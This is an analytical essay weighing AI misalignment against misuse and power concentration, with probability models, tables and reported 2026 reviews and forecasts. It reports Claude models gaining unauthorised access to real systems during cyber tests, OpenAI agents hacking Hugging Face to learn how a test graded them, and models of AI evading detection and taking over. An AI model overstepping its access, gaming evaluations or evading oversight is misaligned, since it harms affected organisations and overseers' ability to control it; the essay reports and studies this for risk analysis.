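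Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as their best guess for the models of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in the risk.

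The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

This is the evidence here that most favours the essay's order. If METR is right, AI was still below T in July, around the time Anthropic judged that its models could help someone make a known weapon. But METR's reason is that AI lacked the capability, which gives no reassurance about what happens above T, when AI may be capable enough to act.

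Misaligned behaviour has also begun to cause small-scale harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In those cases, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so a simple mistake may explain more of their behaviour than in the AISI test. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view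 of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. After incidents of this sort, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The essay's author expected misuse to become a problem long before alignment, which would become one mainly once people could no longer check an AI's work thoroughly. People may already have reached that point. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it had to use Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Misuse and alignment problems have appeared closer together than the author predicted, and neither has yet caused a catastrophe.

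### Would early misuse end anything?

Pessimists can accept most of this and still expect misalignment to take nearly all of the risk. One commenter under the essay explains why. Misuse of weaker AI prevents a later takeover only if the misuse is itself an existential catastrophe, and the commenter doesn't see that happening. A terrorist attack with a known disease might kill millions of people and still leave someone to build a superintelligence a few years later. (What such an attack might do to the later risks is a separate matter.)

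The evidence on present systems supports the commenter. CB-1 is about known weapons. Anthropic doesn't think its models can replace the experts needed for new ones, and the only large trial found little or no help for novices. These results don't suggest that AI now lets a lone fanatic end humanity.

The commenter's claim covers everything short of superintelligence, though, so for systems that don't exist yet it is a forecast. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace a rare expert, which is a far lower bar than defeating humanity. AI may well reach CB-2 some time before T, and during that time people might be able to develop weapons that nobody has made before. There is no good evidence on whether any of those weapons could kill everyone. Pessimists can't easily dismiss the possibility, because their own case assumes that enough intelligence can find new ways to kill everyone. If a superintelligence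 could do this easily, a somewhat weaker system might help a person do it, though with more difficulty.

### Is there time?

The pessimists also reply that the interval between M and T will be too short for much to happen. Anthropic judges that the interval has already begun, at least for known weapons. It hasn't ended yet, so its length can also only be forecast, although there is some evidence about the pace.

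MIRI expects the last stretch to go quickly because AI will take over the work of improving AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data from the company, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic, however, said in September that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its researchers, and that its internal measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period.

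Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change abruptly as models grow. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI progress appears to be accelerating and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control, even over a period of months. That uncertainty also makes it hard to be sure that the interval will be short. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after the recent incidents, so the length of the interval depends partly on people's decisions.

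All this supports taking a short interval seriously, but it doesn't show that the interval will be short. A pessimist who gives misuse almost no weight needs a conclusion nearly that strong.

A short interval would also hinder a human seizure of power more than an attack, because an attack can be over in weeks, while lasting rule takes time to build. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company whose AI learns to do research as well as human scientists in 2029, and whose systems then improve very rapidly. By 2032 AI companies provide most of the US government's tax revenue, but the executives aren't strong enough to dictate terms to other countries until 2035. For most of those six years, they give orders to systems that may be far more intelligent than they are, and the systems obey. The executives' plan can work only if somebody has solved alignment, at least well enough to keep the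 AI loyal to them.

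## The case for weighing the other risks by the futures in which alignment succeeds

Like the executives in Hadshar's story, most people who hoped to rule the world with a superintelligence would need someone to solve alignment first. A person can therefore agree with MIRI that misalignment comes first and is very likely, and still support work on misuse and power concentration, because those risks affect how things go if humanity gets past misalignment.

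The philosopher Toby Ord allows for this view in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He concentrates on AI seizing control because he finds it the most plausible danger from AI. But in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says that experts disagree about which AI threat is greatest, and he lists "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" among the others. How much effort such a risk deserves depends on how much reducing it would improve humanity's chances.

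### What it is worth to prevent each risk

Let m be the stand-alone probability of a misalignment catastrophe and u that of a catastrophe from misuse or power concentration. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is:

survival = (1 − m)(1 − u)

Lowering u by a small amount d raises the chance of survival from (1 − m)(1 − u) to (1 − m)(1 − u + d), an increase of (1 − m)d. Lowering m by d instead raises it by (1 − u)d. So the value of reducing either risk depends on the chance of escaping the other.

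The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with u at 0.20. In the first column, alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, and in the second it is much easier.

| | m = 0.95 | m = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of avoiding both | 4% | 72% |
| Gain from cutting m by one point | 0.80 points | 0.80 points |
| Gain from cutting u by one point | 0.05 points | 0.90 points |
| Gain from removing m altogether | 76 points | 8 points |
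| Gain from removing u altogether | 1 point | 18 points |

In the hard case, reducing misalignment risk by one percentage point is worth 16 times as much as reducing the other risks by one point. In the easier case, it is worth slightly less than the same reduction in the other risks. If both risks were below 10%, a one-point reduction in either would add more than 0.9 points to the chance of avoiding both, so it would matter little which one was reduced.

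The bottom rows illustrate Ord's point that when risks are combined, large ones matter out of proportion to their size. In the hard case, misalignment is less than five times as likely as the other catastrophes, but removing it would do 76 times as much good. Removing misuse helps only in futures that also escape misalignment, and few do. Ord adds that the effect is stronger when the risks are correlated. In the extreme case, where misalignment would ruin every future that misuse would have ruined, removing misuse would save none of them.

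The order of events makes no difference to these gains. If misuse came first, as the Future Fund essay expects, then with m at 0.95 its realised probability would be 20% and its risk share about 21%, up from 1%. But removing it would still add only one percentage point of survival, because misalignment would later ruin 95% of the futures saved from misuse. People would gain some years of life in between, which the formula ignores. Persuading a pessimist that misuse will come first therefore changes their forecast but gives them hardly any more reason to work on misuse.

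These sums, like any shares of probability, don't measure how bad each outcome is. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry that draws on Ord, states the assumption behind them, that the risks differ only in probability.

### Cost, skill and neglect

Reducing one risk by a percentage point may cost much less than reducing the other by the same amount. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how to divide a fixed budget in that case. In their model, each risk has a current chance of survival, s, and an "addressability", a, which is how much that chance rises for each dollar spent. The goal is to maximise the product of the survival chances. The best plan is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio s/a, until that ratio rises to match the next lowest.

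A low chance of survival therefore makes a risk more urgent, even when survival looks almost hopeless. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

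In the hard case, humanity has a 5% chance of escaping misalignment and an 80% chance of escaping the other risks. The first dollar should go to misuse and power concentration only if it would lower the other risks (u) by more than 16 times as many percentage points as it would lower the risk of misalignment (m). That threshold falls as alignment work succeeds. If researchers cut m from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance of escaping misalignment would double, so each point off u would be worth twice as much and the threshold would drop to 8.

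Elga and colleagues also tested whether people follow this logic. In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, after being told the probabilities and the effect of the money. They correctly gave more to the disasters that money could reduce most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted in a second experiment whose instructions put more emphasis on the chances of survival.

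That finding weighs against funding work on misuse simply because every serious risk ought to get something. However, the participants' habit may serve them better outside the experiment. In the model, the last dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the first. Real problems usually have some easy tasks for the first people who work on them, so it matters how neglected a problem is.

Hadshar considers AI-driven power concentration very neglected and knows of a few dozen people, few of them full time, working on it at a handful of organisations. The only public grant round Hadshar knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million, though private funders had more to offer. To see how far this neglect might offset the pessimist's factor of 16, suppose that each doubling of the workforce reduces either risk by the same number of percentage points. The effect of one more person is then inversely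 proportional to the number already working on that risk. If 40 people work on power concentration, and we treat it as the whole of u, a pessimist should assign the next person to it only if more than 640 people work on misalignment. If each doubling instead removed the same fraction of either risk, the threshold would be about 3,000. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate, or whether either is close to the truth.

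For an individual, skill can matter as much as neglect. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the same reasoning to someone choosing a field, with the probability of catastrophe set at 0.9 for AI and 0.1 for biological risk. Humanity is then nine times as likely to survive biological risk as AI risk, so that person has to be nine times better at reducing biological risk than AI risk to justify choosing it. A virologist with no gift for machine learning could easily exceed that ratio.

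Ord suggests a rule of thumb, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, for when we know too little about costs to tell which risk is cheaper to reduce. The world should then spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total. If we measure a risk's contribution by what we would gain by removing it, misuse and power concentration should get $1 of every $77 in the hard case and $18 of every $26 in the easier one.

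Pessimists' belief that alignment is very hard weakens their case for alignment research in particular. If it is as hard as MIRI believes, another year of technical work might barely reduce m. Protection against engineered viruses, by contrast, involves a good deal of ordinary engineering. The international halt that MIRI wants would have to be judged separately. It would also keep superintelligence away from would-be dictators, which would reduce part of u.

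### What people could do about power concentration

Neglect strengthens the case only if there is something useful to do. Hadshar thinks there is, and also thinks the stakes are high because a seizure of power with advanced AI might be permanent. Rulers who no longer depended on soldiers or taxpayers would have little to fear from strikes and uprisings. An AI-run government could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died, and a government that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

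Small groups with unchecked power have a bad record. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. Hadshar concedes that a future under a few rulers might be better than that record suggests, since AI could make everyone rich and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to repress anybody. But almost everyone would still have lost any say in what happened, and other people might never get to correct the rulers' mistaken moral views.

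The proposed measures include training AI to obey the law, so that it would refuse to help with a coup no matter who gave the order, and auditing it for secret loyalties. Contracts between developers and governments could stop any one party from gaining too much influence, and legislatures could have access to the same AI as the executive. Better protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for insiders to conspire.

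Nobody has tried most of this, so Hadshar can't say how much it would help. Some of it could make things worse. Government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so, and detailed public accounts of how to take over a country could inspire someone to try. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind in their existing work, and recommends working on it directly only to those who are well placed to do so.

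Another objection is that concentrated power might reduce other AI risks, because a single developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Hadshar replies that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless, and is unsure which effect is larger. For a pessimist about alignment, even a small effect on m would matter a great deal. If m is 0.95, a measure that lowered u by one percentage point but raised m by a sixteenth of a percentage point would have no net benefit.

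Other measures reduce both risks. An audit that catches a model with a secret loyalty to its makers may also catch one with goals of its own. If an audit cut each risk by one percentage point in the hard case, survival would rise by about 0.86 points, with 0.80 coming from the reduction in misalignment risk alone. The pessimist would therefore have good reason to support the audit even without caring about power concentration.

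### When nobody is sure how hard alignment is

So far m has been either 0.95 or 0.10, but many people find the case for pessimism fairly persuasive without being convinced by it. Suppose someone gives even odds to the two values and keeps u at 0.20 for both. Humanity gets past misalignment with probability 0.05 under one value and 0.90 under the other, so the overall chance is the average, 0.475. The realised probability of a catastrophe from misuse or power concentration is then 0.20 × 0.475 = 0.095.

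This is more than nine times the 0.01 that a convinced pessimist would give. Cutting u by one point now raises the chance of survival by 0.475 points, compared with 0.80 for cutting m by one point, so the ratio has fallen from 16 to about 1.7. At that ratio, modest differences in cost or skill are enough to reverse the ranking.

The easier case accounts for 0.45 of the 0.475 probability of getting past misalignment, or 95%. Work on misuse would therefore almost entirely benefit futures in which alignment turned out to be fairly easy, so its value depends mainly on how dangerous misuse would be in those futures. Misuse might be more dangerous there, if AI that is easy to align also obeys bad people more reliably.

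Someone who leans strongly towards pessimism about alignment might still not come close to sharing the pessimists' view of misuse. The next table shows how confident they would need to be.

| Confidence in the hard case | Chance of getting past misalignment | Realised probability of the other risks | Part of the futures past misalignment that comes from the easier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
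| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 67% |
| 75% | 26.3% | 5.3% | 86% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 95% |

Someone who is 90% confident in the hard case should still give misuse and power concentration nearly three times the probability that a fully convinced pessimist does. At any confidence below about 95%, most of the futures that avoid a misalignment catastrophe are ones in which the hard case is false. Only someone with almost no doubt about the hard case should multiply these risks by 0.05, as the pessimist does.

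For someone who gives the two cases even odds, the other risks make up 15% of the total probability of catastrophe (0.095 out of 0.62). This is well below the midpoint of about 33% between their shares in the hard case (about 1%) and the easier case (64%). The hard case has more weight in the total because catastrophe is far more likely there. But the easier case accounts for far more of the chance that preventing misuse would do some good.

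A pessimist may object that 95% already includes their doubts. It may be an average that gives some weight to alignment being easy and more to its being practically impossible. If so, they are entitled to the discount. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* shows that, when uncertainties about different risks are independent, only the average probability of each risk matters for the choice. A commenter questioned the independence, since some unknowns, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affect several risks at once. The author thought that uncertainty about AI and uncertainty about pandemics would usually be unrelated. Independence is less plausible for two risks that both come from AI.

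Readers of an argument whose conclusion is "if this is right, the chance of catastrophe is 95%" have to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong before settling on their own probability of catastrophe. People who adopt the pessimists' attitude to misuse without fully sharing their confidence have skipped that step.

### Whether the work can wait

Convinced pessimists can accept all of this and still reply that effort should go where most of the probability lies. For them, cutting the risk of misalignment by one percentage point is worth 16 times as much. They may also argue that the other problems can wait. If Bourgon is right about the order of the challenges, people could work out who should wield a superintelligence once they know how to align one.

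The arithmetic strongly favours waiting, if waiting is possible. Somebody who works on power concentration today expects the work to matter in only 5% of futures. Once misalignment is no longer a threat, each percentage point they take off u raises the chance of survival by a full point, which is 20 times as much as the same reduction achieves today. Waiting also avoids wasting effort on power concentration in futures where misalignment causes a catastrophe first.

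But the safeguards may have to exist before anyone solves alignment, because the first group to control an obedient superintelligence might not want to accept new limits on its use, and might not have to. Hadshar warns that people in authority could remove protections that had become inconvenient. That is a problem even for safeguards set up early, but a worse one for safeguards that nobody has yet agreed on. Secret loyalties raise a similar difficulty, because if a developer's current systems have them, later generations used by the government and the army might have them too.

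Opposition to a seizure of power could also become harder to organise. People may rely on AI advisers to understand events that move too fast to follow, and the companies that built those advisers may have biased them, deliberately or by accident. Today, voters, officials and rival companies can still see much of what is going on and act on it. Nearly all of them would benefit from preventing a seizure of power, including most people who are already powerful.

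This applies to some tasks much more than others. Whether military AI should obey the law or the head of state has to be settled before an army depends on the AI, and the same goes for who may give orders to a developer's most capable systems. Deciding how to share the wealth AI creates could probably wait a little longer, as long as the people who would decide had not lost power in the meantime.

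The discount still applies when work has to start early. For someone certain that m is 0.95, reducing u by one point is worth only 0.05 points. The deadline just removes the option of doing the work later, when it would be worth 20 times as much. Such a person might reasonably support a few cheap measures that cannot wait and put everything else into preventing misalignment. At even odds, reducing u by one point is worth 0.475 points, and the same deadline makes a good case for a much larger effort.

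MIRI expects rapid progress, which makes waiting harder. If AI can go from human level to superintelligence in a year or so, there may be very little time between when people learn how to align a superintelligence and when somebody controls one.

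## How much the order and timing of events change the risk shares

A short interval between human-level AI and superintelligence leaves little time to prepare for a seizure of power, and little time for any other catastrophe to happen before an AI takeover. Almost every share calculated so far assumes that misalignment comes first. Dropping that assumption changes some shares a lot and others very little.

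### Swapping the order

This example uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with a stand-alone probability of m = 0.95 for misalignment and u = 0.20 for misuse and power concentration together (from here on, "the other risks"). If the two are independent, then in 190 of 1,000 possible futures, each would cause a catastrophe unless the other did so first. Only misalignment would cause one in 760 futures, only the other risks in 10, and neither in 40.

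The order matters only in the 190 futures where both misalignment and another risk would cause a catastrophe. If misalignment comes first in all 190, it causes the catastrophe in 950 futures and the other risks cause it in 10. If the other risks come first, they cause it in 200 and misalignment causes it in 760. Either way, 960 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe.

If the risks are independent and m and u stay fixed, swapping the order moves mu of the risk from one cause to the other and leaves the total, m + u − mu, unchanged.

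Nobody knows the order for certain, so let q be the probability that misalignment comes first in a future where both catastrophes are on the way. The other risks then lose a fraction q of those futures, and their realised probability is:

u − qmu = u(1 − qm)

The table compares the hard case for alignment with the easier one, keeping u at 0.20.

| Chance that misalignment comes first (q) | Other risks, m = 0.95 | Their share | Other risks, m = 0.10 | Their share |
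| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 18% | 64% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 3% | 18.2% | 65% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 11% | 19% | 68% |
| 0% | 20% | 21% | 20% | 71% |

Order therefore matters most to people who think misalignment is very likely. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the realised probability of the other risks by 1/(1 − m), which is 20 in the hard case and about 1.1 in the easier one. Optimists about alignment can ignore the order, but a pessimist who wants to dismiss misuse on grounds of timing has to be nearly certain that misalignment would come first, as well as that it is a danger. With m at 0.95, keeping the share of the other risks below 2% requires more than 95% confidence that misalignment would come first.

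The size of u limits how much the order can matter. With u at 0.20, the share of the other risks can't exceed 20% even for a person who is certain of a misalignment catastrophe. If u were 0.50, their share in the hard case would range from 3% to 51%, depending on the order. With u at 0.20 and even odds on the hard and easier cases, putting the other risks first raises the other risks' share from 15% to 32%.

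### A head start measured in years

A single probability q doesn't show why one catastrophe would come before another. Suppose instead that the other risks have a hazard of a = 2% a year, starting now. Misalignment has no hazard for the first d years, because AI isn't yet capable of a takeover, and a hazard of b = 30% a year after that. The model ends when the first catastrophe happens. The figures are invented, but both sides describe roughly this pattern, in which the other risks already pose a low hazard and misalignment would pose a high one later.

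The chance that nothing happens in the first d years is exp(−ad). From then on both hazards are constant, so misalignment takes a fraction b/(a + b) of the remaining futures, just as each cause of death in the imaginary drug trial took its share of the combined hazard. The other risks take everything else:

share of the other risks = 1 − exp(−ad) × b/(a + b)

About 90.5% of futures survive a five-year delay, and misalignment ends 93.75% of those, or 85% of all futures. That leaves 15% for the other risks. The next table also gives results for other delays and for hazards of 1% and 5% a year.

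| Years before a takeover is possible | Other risks at 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 5 | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| 10 | 12% | 23% | 48% |

If the other AI catastrophes have a combined risk of 2% a year, each extra year before takeover becomes possible adds a little under two percentage points to their share at first. A more lethal superintelligence does little to reduce this share, because the other catastrophes can happen before takeover is possible. Even if takeover followed as soon as it became possible, a five-year delay would still put their share at 9.5%.

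For small hazards, the share is slightly less than *a* times the number of years we would expect to wait for a misalignment catastrophe if nothing else intervened. In the five-year case, that wait is 5 years plus an average of 3.3 more, and 2% of 8.3 is about 17%, compared with the exact share of 15%.

The shortcut can also be used backwards, to find the hazard that a given share implies. For the other risks to have a share of only 1%, as in the original example, their hazard would have to be about 0.3% a year with no delay, or 0.12% a year with a five-year delay. I find neither figure absurd for events that would end everything, given how little evidence there is that weaker AI could do that. But a pessimist needs an argument for a hazard that low, and forecasts of how soon superintelligence will arrive don't provide one.

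### A way out of the race

In this model, a catastrophe always happens eventually, so its total probability is 100%. A more realistic version adds events that end the risk without a catastrophe, as the preventive operation did for the patients with breast cancer. Two examples are the arrival of an aligned superintelligence that protects people from the remaining dangers and a lasting halt to AI development.

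Suppose an aligned superintelligence arrives at a rate s, and can't arrive before a misaligned one could. After the delay, the three outcomes divide the remaining futures in proportion to a, b and s:

other risks: 1 − exp(−ad) + exp(−ad) × a/(a + b + s)  
misalignment: exp(−ad) × b/(a + b + s)  
safety: exp(−ad) × s/(a + b + s)

If s is 30% a year, the same as b, a superintelligence is equally likely to turn out aligned or misaligned. With the other risks at 2% a year, the results are:

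| Delay | Other risks | Misalignment | Safety | Other risks' share of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 3.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 6% |
| 5 years | 12.4% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 22% |
| 10 years | 20.8% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 34% |

If superintelligence isn't delayed, the possibility of successful alignment reduces both kinds of catastrophe by the same proportion, so the other risks' share of catastrophes stays at 6%. If superintelligence is delayed by five years, the possibility of alignment raises that share from 15% to 22%, because alignment can save only the futures that last until superintelligence, and the other risks have already ended some of them by then.

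This increase is much smaller for someone who is very pessimistic about alignment. If a superintelligence has only a 5% chance of being aligned, s is about 1.6% a year, and the five-year share is 16% instead of 15%.

A halt could come at any time, including during the delay. It ends the race only if it also deals with the AI that people already have. If it prevents a takeover but leaves the other risks running at 2% a year, they have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 50 years. A lasting halt would therefore need to come with protection against misuse.

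### Which danger to face first

Swapping the order did not change the total risk because humanity had to survive both risks either way. Philosophers who argue about the best order for dangerous technologies usually assume instead that surviving superintelligence would remove the other dangers.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect people from nanotechnology and many other threats. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though "with great care".

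McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguished state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Using Ord's estimates, he put the existential risk this century at about 10% from AI and about 8% from the other technological step risks combined, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers.

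With those figures, the total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first and, provided it is aligned, removes the other risks. It is about 17% if humanity has to face the other technologies first. Developing superintelligence first would therefore lower the total risk by roughly seven percentage points, or u(1 − m) in general. For someone who puts m at 0.95 and u at 0.20, the reduction would be one point, because in most futures the superintelligence would not protect anyone.

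Developing superintelligence sooner leaves less time for alignment research. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, building superintelligence seven years earlier so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies would cancel the whole benefit of that order. McAleese preferred to slow those technologies and speed up protective ones, which could improve the order without reducing the time for alignment research.

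His estimates also give a rule for when delay is worthwhile. He put all the state risks together at about 0.003% a year, less than 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research, so a very long delay would be justified if there were no other risks. Faster-growing dangers make the choice closer. If p is the chance that superintelligence would go wrong and a is the yearly hazard of everything else, waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by about a(1 − p), because a catastrophe during that year does lasting damage only in futures where superintelligence would have gone well. If a is 2% and alignment research lowers p by one percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as p is above 50%. A pessimist should therefore want to wait even when the other risks are considerable, but an optimist who puts p at 10% should not.

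Commenters on McAleese's post challenged both of its main assumptions. One doubted that going from 50% to 49% would take about as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers might offset diminishing returns, but later added a version in which progress slows. The same commenter asked why an aligned superintelligence should reduce every other risk to zero. McAleese thought this nearly followed from the definition, since such a system would be friendly and powerful. Another commenter pointed out that governments whose interests conflicted with the system's might go to war against it, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

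Bostrom seems to have become less keen on hurrying. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his 2014 book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable in large part because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

This debate only partly applies to misuse of AI. Humanity could in principle build superintelligence before nanotechnology, but it will almost certainly build AI that is useful to terrorists before AI that can take over the world. Developing AI faster can't reverse that order. It can only shorten the time between the two, which is the delay d in the model.

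### How long the delay might be

The other risks differ in how long they could occur before an AI takeover becomes possible. AI that can help with known weapons seems to exist already, so for that risk the period starts now. A coup that needs military AI of roughly human ability can't begin yet. Its period starts only when AI reaches that level, so it may be much shorter.

Forecasts of that last period have ranged from days to decades. Bostrom thought in 2003 that it might last days. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AI that could do most human jobs, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

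Recent forecasts are mostly shorter. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They wrote that if that pace continued, the same stretch would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Setting aside AI's own contribution to research, they expected it to take even longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

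The forecasters shortened their estimates in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

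*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

These forecasts mainly predict when AI will reach human level at research, and an earlier date doesn't by itself mean a shorter gap between that point and superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Adding more AI researchers may not speed up progress much if they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In that case AI could stay near human level for years, which would give people who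 wanted to misuse it much more time.

Even if we knew when superintelligence would arrive, we would not know when a takeover would happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several moments that people confuse with one another, including the arrival of a capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover and everyone's death. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

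### A gradual loss of control

In the model above, the hazard from misalignment is zero until the delay ends, then jumps to 30% a year. People might lose control more gradually. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a model of how that could happen. In this model, AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and some of that work is uncooperative, meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. People and cooperative AI look for the uncooperative work and fix what they find, while uncooperative AI gets better at avoiding detection.

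Using its central estimates, EleutherAI expects that in about a year, AI will contribute as much to AI development as people do. About 1.4 years later, it expects the uncooperative share of AI's work to pass 10%, which the group treats as the start of high risk. That share eventually settles at around 25%. The timing is very uncertain. Among the simulated futures where the share ends up above 20%, the fastest quarter cross 20% within five months of AI matching the human contribution, and the slowest quarter take more than three years.

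The 10% line is somewhat arbitrary, as the group acknowledges, and crossing it isn't a takeover. The model doesn't estimate when uncooperative AI could defeat humanity. But it has no single moment at which people hand over control, and if that is right, the hazard of misalignment probably rises over several years.

A gradual rise in the hazard of misalignment can give similar risk shares to a sudden start. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from zero now to 30% a year in ten years' time and then stays there, while the other risks together remain at 2% a year. The other risks then have a share of about 13%, compared with 15% if the full misalignment hazard starts suddenly in year five. The shares depend mostly on the average wait for a misalignment catastrophe, which is similar in both cases.

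### What time horizons can show

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If the original pace holds, the time horizon will be 64 times as long in two years.

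The trend looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every four months, an error of that size shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by only about five months. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that the reanalysis could not test and that could change the doubling time.

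Estimating the time until takeover from this trend is much harder. Nobody knows whether a model that finishes a year-long software task half the time could defeat humanity, or what time horizon would be enough. Even forecasts of automated coding are sensitive to how one extends the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about whether the doublings speed up could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

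Time horizons are also a poor guide to work that is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would presumably require a lot of judgement, as would running a research programme without human help. If AI improves more slowly at such work, the delay could be longer than the software trend suggests. Meanwhile, a model good at checkable technical tasks might already be useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

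### Putting the forecasts into the model

If the other risks have a hazard of 2% a year and a takeover becomes possible in one year, their share is 8%. Their share is 11% if a takeover becomes possible in two and a half years, which is close to when EleutherAI's central path enters high risk. Both shares are near the 6% that the other risks would have with no delay, so the short forecasts support the pessimists on timing.

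At these short delays, the hazard of the other risks matters more than the exact date. With a delay of two and a half years, raising that hazard from 1% to 5% a year raises their share from 6% to 24%. None of the forecasts measures this hazard. McAleese quotes Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics as 1 in 30 this century, which is about 0.03% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, engineered pandemics would have a share of under 0.5% even with a ten-year delay. But an even spread is a poor guide if AI makes biological weapons much easier to develop over the next few years, and the estimate doesn't include power concentration.

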